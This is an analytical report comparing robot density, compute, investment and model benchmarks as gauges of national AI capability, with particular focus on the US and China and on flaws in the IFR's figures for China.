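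The best evidence that robots can learn from each other's experience comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes an experiment with 96 robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. The robots shared one model, already trained on human demonstrations and corrections. They then practised by themselves, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table. After a failure, software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments. The model then trained on those moments more often.

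On one task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the model's success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. With a smaller fleet of 16 robots, the rate reached only 86.7%, and with eight the model ended up worse than it started.

The researchers also tried 16 robots without the search for relevant moments, training the model on the fleet's successful attempts instead. Its success rate fell to 64.2%, 15 points below the starting level. More data from working robots can therefore make a model worse if nobody selects what it learns from. The experiment used tabletop tasks, a single type of robot and attendants on hand, so it doesn't show that a production line would yield the same gains.

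### What a welding arm adds

Most installed robots work very differently from AgiBot's. When an arm welds car doors on a fixed program, its next movement depends only on how far the program has run. A vision-language-action model has to learn how $A_t$ should change when $o_t$ changes, but the arm repeats the same motion for every door, so a network trained only on that data would learn to ignore its cameras.

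Many industrial robot arms have no cameras. VerWey lists vision as optional on these robots, whose standard sensors measure the angle of each joint.

The welding arm's records of motor current and weld quality could train a model to predict breakdowns or catch bad joints. That is worthwhile industrial AI, but it wouldn't train a robot to pick up an unfamiliar object. Luong's own factory example is of this kind. High-definition cameras at a plant in Guangdong fed an AI inspection system that cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. The plant could have installed those cameras without owning any robots.

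Robot companies behave as if they get little from the factory robots already installed. AgiBot has people steer about 100 humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, largely to collect data. That is up to about 1,700 robot-hours a day, more than Figure's robot logged in eleven months at BMW. AgiBot probably wouldn't pay for this if China's roughly 2 million factory robots already produced the data it needs.

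Even good data may not stay in the country that produces it. AgiBot and Fourier, another Chinese robot maker, have published open training datasets that foreign laboratories can use. Luong reports the opposite problem within China, where the AI entrepreneur Tang Jie has described high-quality data as fragmented and scattered.

### Where countries stand in physical AI

VerWey's assessment of national positions doesn't show that the countries with the most robots are also strong in robot software, as they should be if factory robots contributed directly to physical AI.

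| Area | Position by country |
|---|---|
| Research, 2018–2023 | China published 28% of robotics articles, the United States 16% and Japan 7%; American articles averaged about 19 citations, Chinese 10 and Japanese 6 |
| Patents | Chinese filings grew fastest from 2015 to 2019, mostly for use at home; the United States led China 34% to 24% in one count of technology firms' filings in late 2023 |
| Investment | 327 American companies received robotics investment over the past decade, against 263 Chinese and 60 British |
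| Robot models and software | American firms moved first and lead; Chinese firms are following |
| Components | Japanese and German suppliers are strongest; Chinese firms are gaining share at home |
| Humanoid makers | China has at least twice as many as the United States |

Countries with many robots do well in the hardware rows, while the United States leads in software and investment. South Korea has the world's highest robot density, but the only Korean robot-model company VerWey names was valued at $15 million in its first funding round. The American start-up Skild AI raised $500 million in a single round in 2025.

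Some of the market estimates are out of date. VerWey repeats one that gives the established makers ABB, Fanuc, Yaskawa and KUKA 75% of the world market for industrial robots. Chinese makers sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, nearly a third of all robots installed worldwide, so the four companies are very unlikely to still have 75% of the market by number of units unless the Chinese total includes KUKA, which has a Chinese owner. In February VerWey also put humanoid shipments in the hundreds, but every count for the first half of 2026 is far higher.

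| Source of the count | What it covers | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World shipments | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World shipments | Over 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Chinese makers' shipments | Over 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | China's shipments | Over 40,000 |

Several reports, including TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), agree that China accounted for about 97% of global humanoid robot shipments, but counts of the total differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares the three lower counts, and the highest comes from Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, on a state-run news site. A forecaster should therefore trust the share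 and treat any growth rate with caution. Shipments also include robots that do no production work. Liao describes factory humanoids as working on trial lines, and even 40,000 in six months is small compared with the number of ordinary robots that Chinese factories install.

The best-known robot models are still mostly American, including Physical Intelligence's π series, Nvidia's GR00T and Google's Gemini Robotics. China has ByteDance's GR-RL and the Shanghai AI Lab's InternVLA-M1, which is built on a language model from Alibaba. The 96 AgiBot robots ran π0, an American model. A country can have many robots and still depend on foreign models, but it can also use its own fleet to improve a foreign model. Luong has the second possibility in mind, and the AgiBot result makes it more credible than it was a year ago.

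### How far learned robots have got

Robots that perceive and decide for themselves remain a small fraction of the industrial robots in use. In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded five industrial tasks for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. Only picking and placing varied items, as Amazon's Vulcan arm does in warehouses, had reached commercial production. In the laboratory, robots could sort parcels on a conveyor but still had significant limits in connecting cables inside a computer case and inserting small objects. Furniture assembly was at an early research stage. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and demonstrations rarely showed a skill carrying over to new objects or places.

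Part of that assessment is already out of date. By October, AgiBot's robots could place two screws in a stool and tighten them with a screwdriver in 93.3% of trials. But they had trained on the same stool, so whether they can apply the skill to other furniture is still an open question.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test at Siemens's factory in Erlangen, Germany. The team adapted Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to the single task of picking a transparent bag of accessories out of a pile and pushing it into a box so that the lid would close. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in total, and added lights and fixtures to keep the scene constant. The final success rate still fell short of expectations. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top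 of the product. Siemens's strong robot base, including its factory, engineers and robot arms, was not enough to make the model reliable.

Robots do even worse in rooms that nobody has arranged for them. In a 2025 contest on household chores, the best team completed 12.4% of tasks. The contest took place in simulated homes, although Stanford HAI calls these "real household tasks" in its highlights.

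### What would show the mechanism at work

A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same robot model, one with data from robots on working production lines and one without, and compare them in plants that had supplied no data. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes a suitable loop, in which a robot gathers data while doing useful work, people or software select the reliable part, and developers retrain the model before sending the robot out again. The view would have much stronger support if the gain grew with the number of plants, as it did with the number of robots in AgiBot's experiment, and carried over to tasks the plants had never recorded.

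A national advantage would need separate evidence, because models, datasets and cheap robots all cross borders. Chinese developers would have to improve their models with data from Chinese factories and keep a lead that foreign rivals couldn't close by downloading those models and datasets or buying the same robots. In that case, the number of robots with cameras and learned controllers, and the hours of usable recordings they produce, would be better indicators than the IFR's totals.

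## The view that models, computing power and investment are the better gauge

Both arguments so far rely on signs of AI strength in factories. People who mainly care about frontier capability think this is needlessly indirect. To judge whether a country can build leading AI models, an analyst can test the models and count the chips, researchers and money behind them. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the geopolitical version of this case. They argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead.

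### From money to models

Developing a frontier model takes money for chips, buildings, electricity and staff. Only a few firms can supply the chips. Companies such as Nvidia design them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading ones, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the main makers of the fast memory the chips need. The developer, or a cloud company that rents to it, installs the chips in a data centre with a very large power supply. Training Grok 3, a model from the American company xAI, took more than 100 megawatts, according to Stanford HAI.

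Researchers collect and clean the data, design the network and run the training, which can last more than 100 days for a leading model. The amount of computation is

$C = N \times p \times u \times T$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the operations each can do per second, $u$ is the share of that peak speed they actually reach, and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds. To take round numbers, 100,000 chips that each do $10^{15}$ operations per second, at 40% of peak for 100 days, perform about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Epoch AI makes estimates of this kind when a developer doesn't publish its own figure.

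More computation generally gives a better model, but the choice of data also matters. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small American model, matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because its developers selected their data very carefully.

Factory robots play almost no part in developing AI models, except in chip plants, where robot arms carry the wafers. But most of the plants that make leading AI chips are in Taiwan, and the companies that train models with those chips are elsewhere. Robot installations in Taiwan grew 33% in 2024, faster than in any other major market, yet Taiwan isn't on Stanford HAI's list of places that produced notable models in 2025.

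Investment and chip purchases are also useful for forecasting. Companies raise money, build data centres, train models and then release them, so these two measures should lead model quality by months or perhaps a couple of years. This expectation doesn't depend on a theory of how industrial robots relate to AI capability.

### Models, chips and money by country

| Country | Notable AI models, 2025 | Data centres, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 |
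|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 5,427 | $285.9 billion |
| China | 30 | 449 | $12.4 billion |
| South Korea | 5 | Not listed | $1.8 billion |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 523 | $5.9 billion |
| France | 1 | 322 | $4.4 billion |
| Canada | 1 | 337 | $4.3 billion |
| Germany | Not listed | 529 | $3.9 billion |
| Japan | Not listed | 222 | $1.1 billion |

All these figures come from Stanford HAI. Germany and Japan are two of the world's five largest buyers of industrial robots, and neither is on the list for notable models.

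The counts also have weaknesses. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, because a model advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, which changes the totals between editions. A handful of companies account for most of the list. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 notable models of 2025, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, so Alibaba alone produced more than twice as many as South Korea.

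The number of data centres is probably the least useful column. It doesn't account for their size, and it puts China behind Germany and the United Kingdom, a ranking that people who follow AI don't find credible. Computing power is a much better measure. Epoch AI now estimates it by country from customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Ho (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

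Ho adds that China has about 18% of the chips, nearly twice its share of the computing power, and attributes the difference to weaker chip models and American export controls. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips by unit, as the IFR counts robots, would overstate China's computing power.

Customs records also miss smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz interprets the mismatch as a possible sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Import figures also don't show who uses the chips, which may be a company renting computing power from another country.

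Private investment figures cover only the money that investors put into AI companies. They leave out what established companies spend from their own funds, and Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. They also leave out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, although that total is smaller than one year of American private investment. The figures also depend heavily on single deals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was more than three times that year's private AI investment in all of China.

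The table suggests that inputs are not a reliable guide to output. The United States is first in each column, but the rankings below it differ considerably. South Korea is third in notable models and twelfth in private investment. The United Kingdom is third in investment but has only one notable model, and India attracted $4.1 billion but is not on the list of countries with notable models. Talent is no better a guide. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, but neither is on the list.

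Inputs seem to understate AI capability in China, the most important case. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total grows 3.3-fold a year, so if the two countries' shares had been steady, China would now have what the United States had about 20 months ago ($\ln 7.2 / \ln 3.3 \approx 1.65$ years). Based on computing power alone, we would expect Chinese models to be well over a year behind, but the next comparisons show that the gap is a matter of months.

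Several things could explain the difference. American computing power is split among many companies, and much of it serves users rather than training, so no single American model gets seven times the computing power of a Chinese one. Chinese developers can also learn from what the leaders publish, and they may train more efficiently. American models seem to use more computation, but Stanford HAI cautions that nobody can fully confirm this because the leading American companies have stopped reporting how much they use.

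### How far Chinese models are behind

The best-known figure for the gap between American and Chinese models is the 2.7% American lead on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464.

The percentage itself doesn't mean much. Arena's scores resemble chess ratings, where only the differences between players matter and the starting point is arbitrary. If Arena had set its whole scale 1,000 points lower, the same gap of 39 points would come out as 8.4%. It is better to turn the points into votes. In the usual chess formula, a model that leads by $D$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

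$P = \dfrac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$

which is about 56% for 39 points. People would prefer the American model's answer slightly more often than not. In February 2025 the gap was only five points, between OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which is practically a coin toss.

Stanford HAI also cites an analysis that criticizes Arena. It argues that companies may be able to test several versions of a model before making one public, and that access to Arena's data helps them score better. A good rank could partly reflect practice on Arena.

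Analysts increasingly measure the gap in time instead. They usually compare closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. This roughly compares the two countries because the leading closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed to keep scores comparable over time. He measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

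In October, Barry of Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag in cybersecurity was about twice as long. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a version of it for hacking and defending computer systems. The best open-weight model on that version, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

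The two estimates differ for at least three reasons.

Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure measure different skills. On its general index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026, which is closer to Raschka's figure.

They also cover different models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, after the cybersecurity comparison, so the best open-weight model available to Barry was an older one. The cybersecurity evidence is also thinner, since some scores come from only a few tests.

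A model's measured lag depends on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days a month later, although the model hadn't changed. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since October 23. Counted from that day, the lag was 52 days. Five days after Moonshot published the weights, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's general index.

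The choice of test can change the result just as much. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers sometimes train on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. The UK's AI Security Institute also got different results from different tests when it compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with Anthropic's models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and like one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.

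American and British officials describe GLM-5.2 differently, though their accounts can both be true. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The British institute emphasised that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found in earlier tests.

A fixed set of tests becomes too easy as models improve, so old leads seem to vanish once the tests can no longer distinguish the models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore uses tests suited to each period and sets the best result of that period to 100. On that scale Meta's open model Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was within 1.4 points of GPT-4o.

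The open-weight lag may slightly overstate how far behind China is, because some Chinese models are not open-weight. In March 2026 the top Chinese model on Arena, Dola-Seed-2.0, scored ten points more than the top open-weight model. All of these comparisons also cover only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The true lag would be longer if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, which seems plausible but is hard to check.

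A careful forecaster would put the United States ahead on all of these measures, by two to seven months depending on the skill. Robot data can't give such a precise estimate of frontier capability.

### Why robots might come after AI

A second argument is that a country's AI will improve first and its robots will multiply later. AI has learned office work, and software in particular, much faster than physical work. A program that fails does little harm and a computer can try again within seconds, while a robot that fails may break something and needs a person to put things back in place. AI research is mostly software and analysis, so AI that helps with research can speed up the next generation of AI.

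The order in which models are learning to do office tasks fits this account reasonably well. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, but badly on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. None of the models could reliably replace Epoch AI's staff, so the first stage of the sequence is still far from complete.

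AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* states the link between the two stages most strongly. It argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Steering a robot from a distance is already a remote job, and the people who collect training data by guiding AgiBot's humanoids do something close to it every day. If the argument is right, advanced AI would bring capable robots with it, and a country wouldn't need a large stock of older robots to get them.

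Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out what might follow. It uses the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which AI and robots build more factories and more robots, so that output grows faster and faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases:

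1. AI directs human workers, who still do the physical work.
2. Machines build more machines without people.
3. Factories assemble products atom by atom.

Robot numbers might hardly change in the first phase, because its purpose is to make human manual labor more productive. They would start to climb steeply in the second.

Nobody knows how steeply output would grow. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week, within the limits of natural resources. Another Forethought project uses input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly an economy could copy itself if labour were free. Its main estimate is a doubling roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

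Robot production today is far below that. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that output doubles every eight years. It puts production of four-legged robots at 81,000, doubling every 10 months, and of humanoids at 16,000, doubling every six months. Epoch AI trusts the humanoid trend least because it starts from a small base. If the humanoid and arm trends both continued, humanoid output would overtake arms in a little under three years.

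When demand rose suddenly in the most comparable cases, including American production in the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, growth rates increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For robotic arms, a speed-up of that size would still mean a doubling time of around four to six years. These estimates are based on production with ordinary human engineers and workers, so they describe the world before any industrial explosion. Much faster growth in one country would be a sign that such an explosion had begun there.

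Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether a country could lose the race to artificial general intelligence and still win the race to industrial dominance. Some arithmetic shows what that depends on. If two countries' robot numbers double every $d$ years, and one starts with $k$ times as many robots, the other needs

$t = d \log_2 k$

years to reach the same number. China installed about 9.2 times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025, and installations are a rough stand-in for how many robots a country can put to work. Since $\log_2 9.2$ is about 3.2, the value of China's lead depends on the doubling time.

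| Doubling time | What a 9.2-fold lead in robots is worth |
|---|---|
| 8 years, as for robotic arms now | About 26 years |
| 1 year, Forethought's conservative estimate | About 3 years |
| 1 month | About 3 months |
| 1 week | About 3 weeks |

The American lead in models is about three months on Raschka's measure. If robot numbers doubled every month, the two leads would be worth about the same. Slower growth would make China's head start in robots worth more, and faster growth would make the American lead in AI worth more. This toy calculation assumes that both countries grow at the same rate, and it ignores China's much smaller supply of computing power, which might limit how many robots it could run with good models. Still, it shows why robot counts could become very informative later, even if they are nearly useless for judging AI models today. Robot production would then be a better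 measure than robot density, because doubling the number of robots requires factories that can make them.

A weak point in the argument about order is the assumption that AI can learn physical skills without large numbers of robots at work. If data from working robots turns out to be essential, as Luong's "physical loop" implies, a large fleet has to come before capable robots, and countries like China have a head start. The evidence is mixed. Neuromeka's soldering arms needed very little data, but AgiBot's model gained much more from a large fleet than from a small one.

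### Countries that build no frontier model

The direct measures provide a lot of information about the United States and China but very little about other countries. Stanford HAI lists only seven places with notable models in 2025, and four of them have one each. Most of the 147 economies in Microsoft's data would tie at zero, so the number of models can't be used to rank Poland against Vietnam or to tell whether either is improving. Private investment data cover more countries, but outside the top two the sums are so small that one large deal can change the ranking. The lag between Claude and Kimi is no help in forecasting AI's effect on a middle-income country.

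Models, computing power and investment also don't measure how much a country uses AI. The United States is well down the ranking for generative AI use, while Stanford HAI names Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is on the notable-model list, among the countries that use AI more than their incomes predict. Countries can use models built abroad, and open-weight releases make this easier. When Moonshot publishes a model three months behind the frontier, firms in countries that will never train such a model can run one close to the best.

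## The view that robot density mostly reflects industry mix, wages, ageing and the way workers are counted

Sceptics argue that robot density is a poor indicator of national AI capability because it mostly reflects a country's industries, wages and age structure, and that China's figure depended on which workers were counted. Density can seem useful because the IFR publishes it for about 40 countries, while data on models, computing power and investment are of little help for countries below the top two.

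Nobody has set out this whole view in one place. It combines economists' research on why firms buy robots with simple arithmetic on the IFR's published figures. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the research is more open to argument.

### Which factories a country has

Robots suit some factories much better than others. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the traits of the best candidates: repetitive tasks, predictable surroundings, large volumes, a need for precision and enough money for expensive equipment. Car and electronics plants fit best. They took 47% of the world's new robots in 2024, based on Müller's totals for the two industries.

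A country's density is a weighted average of the densities of its industries:

$D = \sum_j s_j d_j$

Here $s_j$ is the share of manufacturing workers in industry $j$, and $d_j$ is that industry's own density. As an invented example, suppose car plants in every country have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers and all other factories have 100. A country with 10% of its factory workers in car plants has a density of 240, and a country with 2% has 128. The first country looks almost twice as automated, although its firms are no better at adopting technology than firms in the second.

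The IFR itself attributes South Korea's record robot density partly to the country's electronics and car industries, which are the biggest customers for robots. It attributes Singapore's second place to the country's small number of manufacturing workers.

Industry mix also affects how robot installations change over time. Brazil installed almost 4,300 robots in 2025, up 38%, and its car industry installed almost 2,100 of them, up 212%, according to the IFR. Those percentages imply that car makers installed about 1,400 more robots than the year before, while the country as a whole installed about 1,200 more, so installations in all other industries combined fell. The IFR thinks investment by Chinese car companies likely caused the car industry's increase. If so, the 38% rise mostly reflects a few decisions by foreign car companies rather than growth in Brazil's technological capability.

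China's boom is broader, but by less than the total suggests. Xinhua reports 96,400 new robots in electrical and electronics plants in 2025 (up 16%), 78,900 in car plants (up 38%) and 78,700 in metal and machinery plants (up 44%). Those increases add up to about 59,000 robots, all of China's increase that year, so the rest of Chinese industry, from food to textiles, bought about as many robots as in 2024.

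European surveys avoid this problem by counting firms that use robots. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts a car plant with a thousand robots as one adopter, the same as a bakery with one. This is close to the measure that Ding's theory of diffusion needs. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, compared the Eurostat and IFR rankings and found that they differ most for Finland, which has almost no car industry. But surveys can also disagree with each other. The European Investment Bank's survey found considerably more robot use in 2018 than Eurostat's did, probably because it used different methods and asked a different question.

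### Wages

A robot that replaces a worker saves more money where workers cost more. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants American factories to automate faster, tried to remove this effect for 27 countries in *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018).

ITIF took the average pay of manufacturing workers in each country and estimated how many months a $250,000 robot system would take to pay for itself if it ran two shifts a day and replaced two operators on each. In South Korea, where workers cost $45,960 a year, the answer was 15 months, or 0.41 times the average for all the countries. ITIF's explanation of the next steps is hard to follow, but its Korean example fits a simple rule:

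$E_i = \bar{D} \times \dfrac{\bar{P}}{P_i}$

$E_i$ is the expected density in country $i$, $\bar{D}$ is the world average density (85 in 2017), $P_i$ is the country's payback time and $\bar{P}$ is the average payback time. For South Korea this gives 85 ÷ 0.41, or about 207 robots per 10,000 workers. South Korea had 710, about 3.4 times as many.

| Country | Rank by density, 2017 | Rank after wage adjustment | Robots compared with the expected number |
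|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 239% above |
| Thailand | Outside the top five | 3 | 159% above |
| China | Outside the top five | 4 | 153% above |
| Japan | 4 | 7 | 27% above |
| Germany | 3 | 10 | 18% below |
| Sweden | 5 | 12 | 39% below |
| United States | 7 | 16 | 49% below |

Thailand and China gain most from the adjustment, and high-wage countries lose. The United States drops nine places, and Germany and Sweden drop seven each. Switzerland ranks second from the bottom, 84% below its expected density.

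The Swiss result is a reason for caution because it puts Switzerland almost level with Russia, which was 88% below its expected level and had four robots per 10,000 workers. The rule assumes that a country where robots pay for themselves twice as fast should have twice as many of them, and ITIF didn't estimate that relationship from data. If robot purchases respond less strongly to wages than this, the method sets expected robot numbers too high for rich countries. Still, the exercise shows that a plausible adjustment for one ordinary economic factor can reorder the ranking.

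ITIF doesn't think the size of a country's car industry explains the differences. Brazil, Canada, France, Italy, Spain and the United States all had fairly large car industries relative to their manufacturing sectors but lagged in robot adoption, while China did well with a car industry that was small for its economy. ITIF gives more weight to policy. Singapore let firms write off the full cost of robots in the first year, South Korea offered a tax credit for new equipment, and Chinese provinces announced very large subsidies. Guangdong alone planned 943 billion yuan (about $135 billion), which ITIF found hard to believe. The Boston Consulting Group put Chinese subsidies at around $6 billion.

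So the part of robot density that wages don't explain partly reflects how much a government wants robots. This may still help forecast AI, because a government that pays for robots may also pay for AI. But a government's desire for robots is different from firms' ability to absorb new technology, and a forecaster could measure it more directly by looking at subsidies.

### Ageing

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) links differences in robot adoption between countries to ageing. It argues that industrial robots mainly replace people aged 21 to 55, who do most of the manual work in factories. As a population ages, these workers become scarce and expensive, so firms buy machines to do their jobs.

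They tested this on 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, using the IFR's data. Their main equation is

$\dfrac{\Delta R_c}{L_c} = \beta \, \text{Aging}_c + \Gamma X_c + \varepsilon_c$

where $\Delta R_c$ is the average yearly change in country $c$'s robot stock and $L_c$ is its industrial employment in 1990, in thousands of workers. $\text{Aging}_c$ is the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. It runs past the end of the robot data because a firm that buys a robot expects to use it for a decade or more. $X_c$ stands for other characteristics, such as income per person, population and average schooling, and $\varepsilon_c$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

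They kept employment fixed at its 1990 level so that layoffs couldn't inflate the measure.

Ageing alone explained about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. With controls for other country characteristics, the coefficient on ageing was 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. The ratio of older to middle-aged workers rose by roughly 20 percentage points more in Germany than in the United States. This corresponds to 0.15 extra robots per thousand workers per year, or about three per thousand over the whole period, which is half of the gap in robot adoption between the two countries.

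Ageing might go along with something else that leads firms to automate, such as better education. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which automation in the 2000s can't have affected, and found a very similar pattern. They also checked that South Korea, which was ageing fastest and adopting the most robots, wasn't producing the result by itself. Some estimates shrank, but all stayed statistically significant.

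The most useful finding for forecasting AI is that countries that aged faster did not buy more computers, although they also bought more numerically controlled machines, automatic welders and other equipment that replaces manual workers. If the same is true of software that helps people do office work, the part of a country's robot adoption that comes from ageing is little help in predicting how its offices will use AI. It might still help predict the use of factory AI that does the jobs of scarce manual workers.

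Ageing accounts for 35% of the variation in the study's main results, and adding broad regional differences raises the total only to 48%, so the study doesn't show that density "mostly" reflects ageing. The paper's introduction makes a looser claim, that ageing accounts for close to half of the variation in robots and other automation. MIT News gives a lower share for robot imports, 20%. The data end in 2014, before most of China's robots existed. They also leave out Japan, because the IFR changed what it counted there, and the United Arab Emirates, which now leads the world in AI user share.

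The separate effects cannot be added together, because ageing works largely by making factory workers more expensive, so adjusting for wages already removes part of its effect. ITIF looked at an earlier version of the ageing study and thought the correlation was too weak to explain the gaps that remained in ITIF's own ranking. A fair test of whether robot density predicts national AI capability would include wages, ageing and industry mix in the baseline, then check whether density improves the prediction.

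### How China fell from third to 22nd

In November 2024 the IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, behind only South Korea and Singapore. In the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, Takayuki Ito, then the federation's president, called this an achievement despite a "huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people".

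That workforce is far too small. ameliakmichael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a post on the newsletter platform Substack, worked it out from the IFR's own numbers by turning the density formula around:

$\text{workers} = 10{,}000 \times \dfrac{\text{robots}}{\text{density}}$

China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 robots per 10,000 workers implies about 37 million workers. The same calculation for the United States gives 12.9 million, which matches the official American count. For China, ameliakmichael found a similar figure, 35.8 million, in the national statistical yearbook. But that figure covers only "urban non-private units", a category that dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies, which now employ most of China's factory workers. The 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees across all kinds of employer,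 plus 18 million self-employed people. With 105 million workers, China's density is about 167, well below the American 295.

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024) supports the larger number. It put employment in industrial companies at 114.3 million at the end of 2023. That total includes mining and utilities as well as manufacturing, so 105 million for manufacturing alone is about what one would expect.

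The next yearbook, Müller's *World Robotics 2025* (September 2025), repeated the mistake, giving China a density of 567 for 2024. The IFR counted 2,027,000 robots in China that year (*China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025), so the density implies a workforce of 35.7 million. This matches the yearbook's count of urban non-private workers to within rounding, so the Substack post is very likely right about the cause.

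In April 2026 the IFR switched to updated figures from China's statistics bureau. This put China's density for 2024 at 166, which ranked 22nd in the world and sixth in Asia. The critic added a note to the post pointing out how close this was to 167, but the two figures are for different years and are based on different workforces.

| Figure for China | Year | Robots | Density | Implied manufacturing workers |
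|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, published November 2024 | 2023 | 1.76 million | 470 | 37 million |
| ameliakmichael's estimate | 2023 | 1.76 million | 167 | 105 million |
| IFR, published September 2025 | 2024 | 2.03 million | 567 | 36 million |
| IFR, published April 2026 | 2024 | 2.03 million | 166 | 122 million |
| Implied by the IFR's growth rate | 2023 | 1.76 million | 142 | 124 million |

The last row follows from the IFR's statement that China's density rose by 17% in 2024. Dividing the 2024 figure of 166 by 1.17 gives about 142 for 2023. At that density, 1.76 million robots imply about 124 million workers, which is close to the 123 million total of the critic's 105 million employees and 18 million self-employed people. The IFR hasn't publicly explained its new count, but it probably now includes the self-employed, whom the critic left out.

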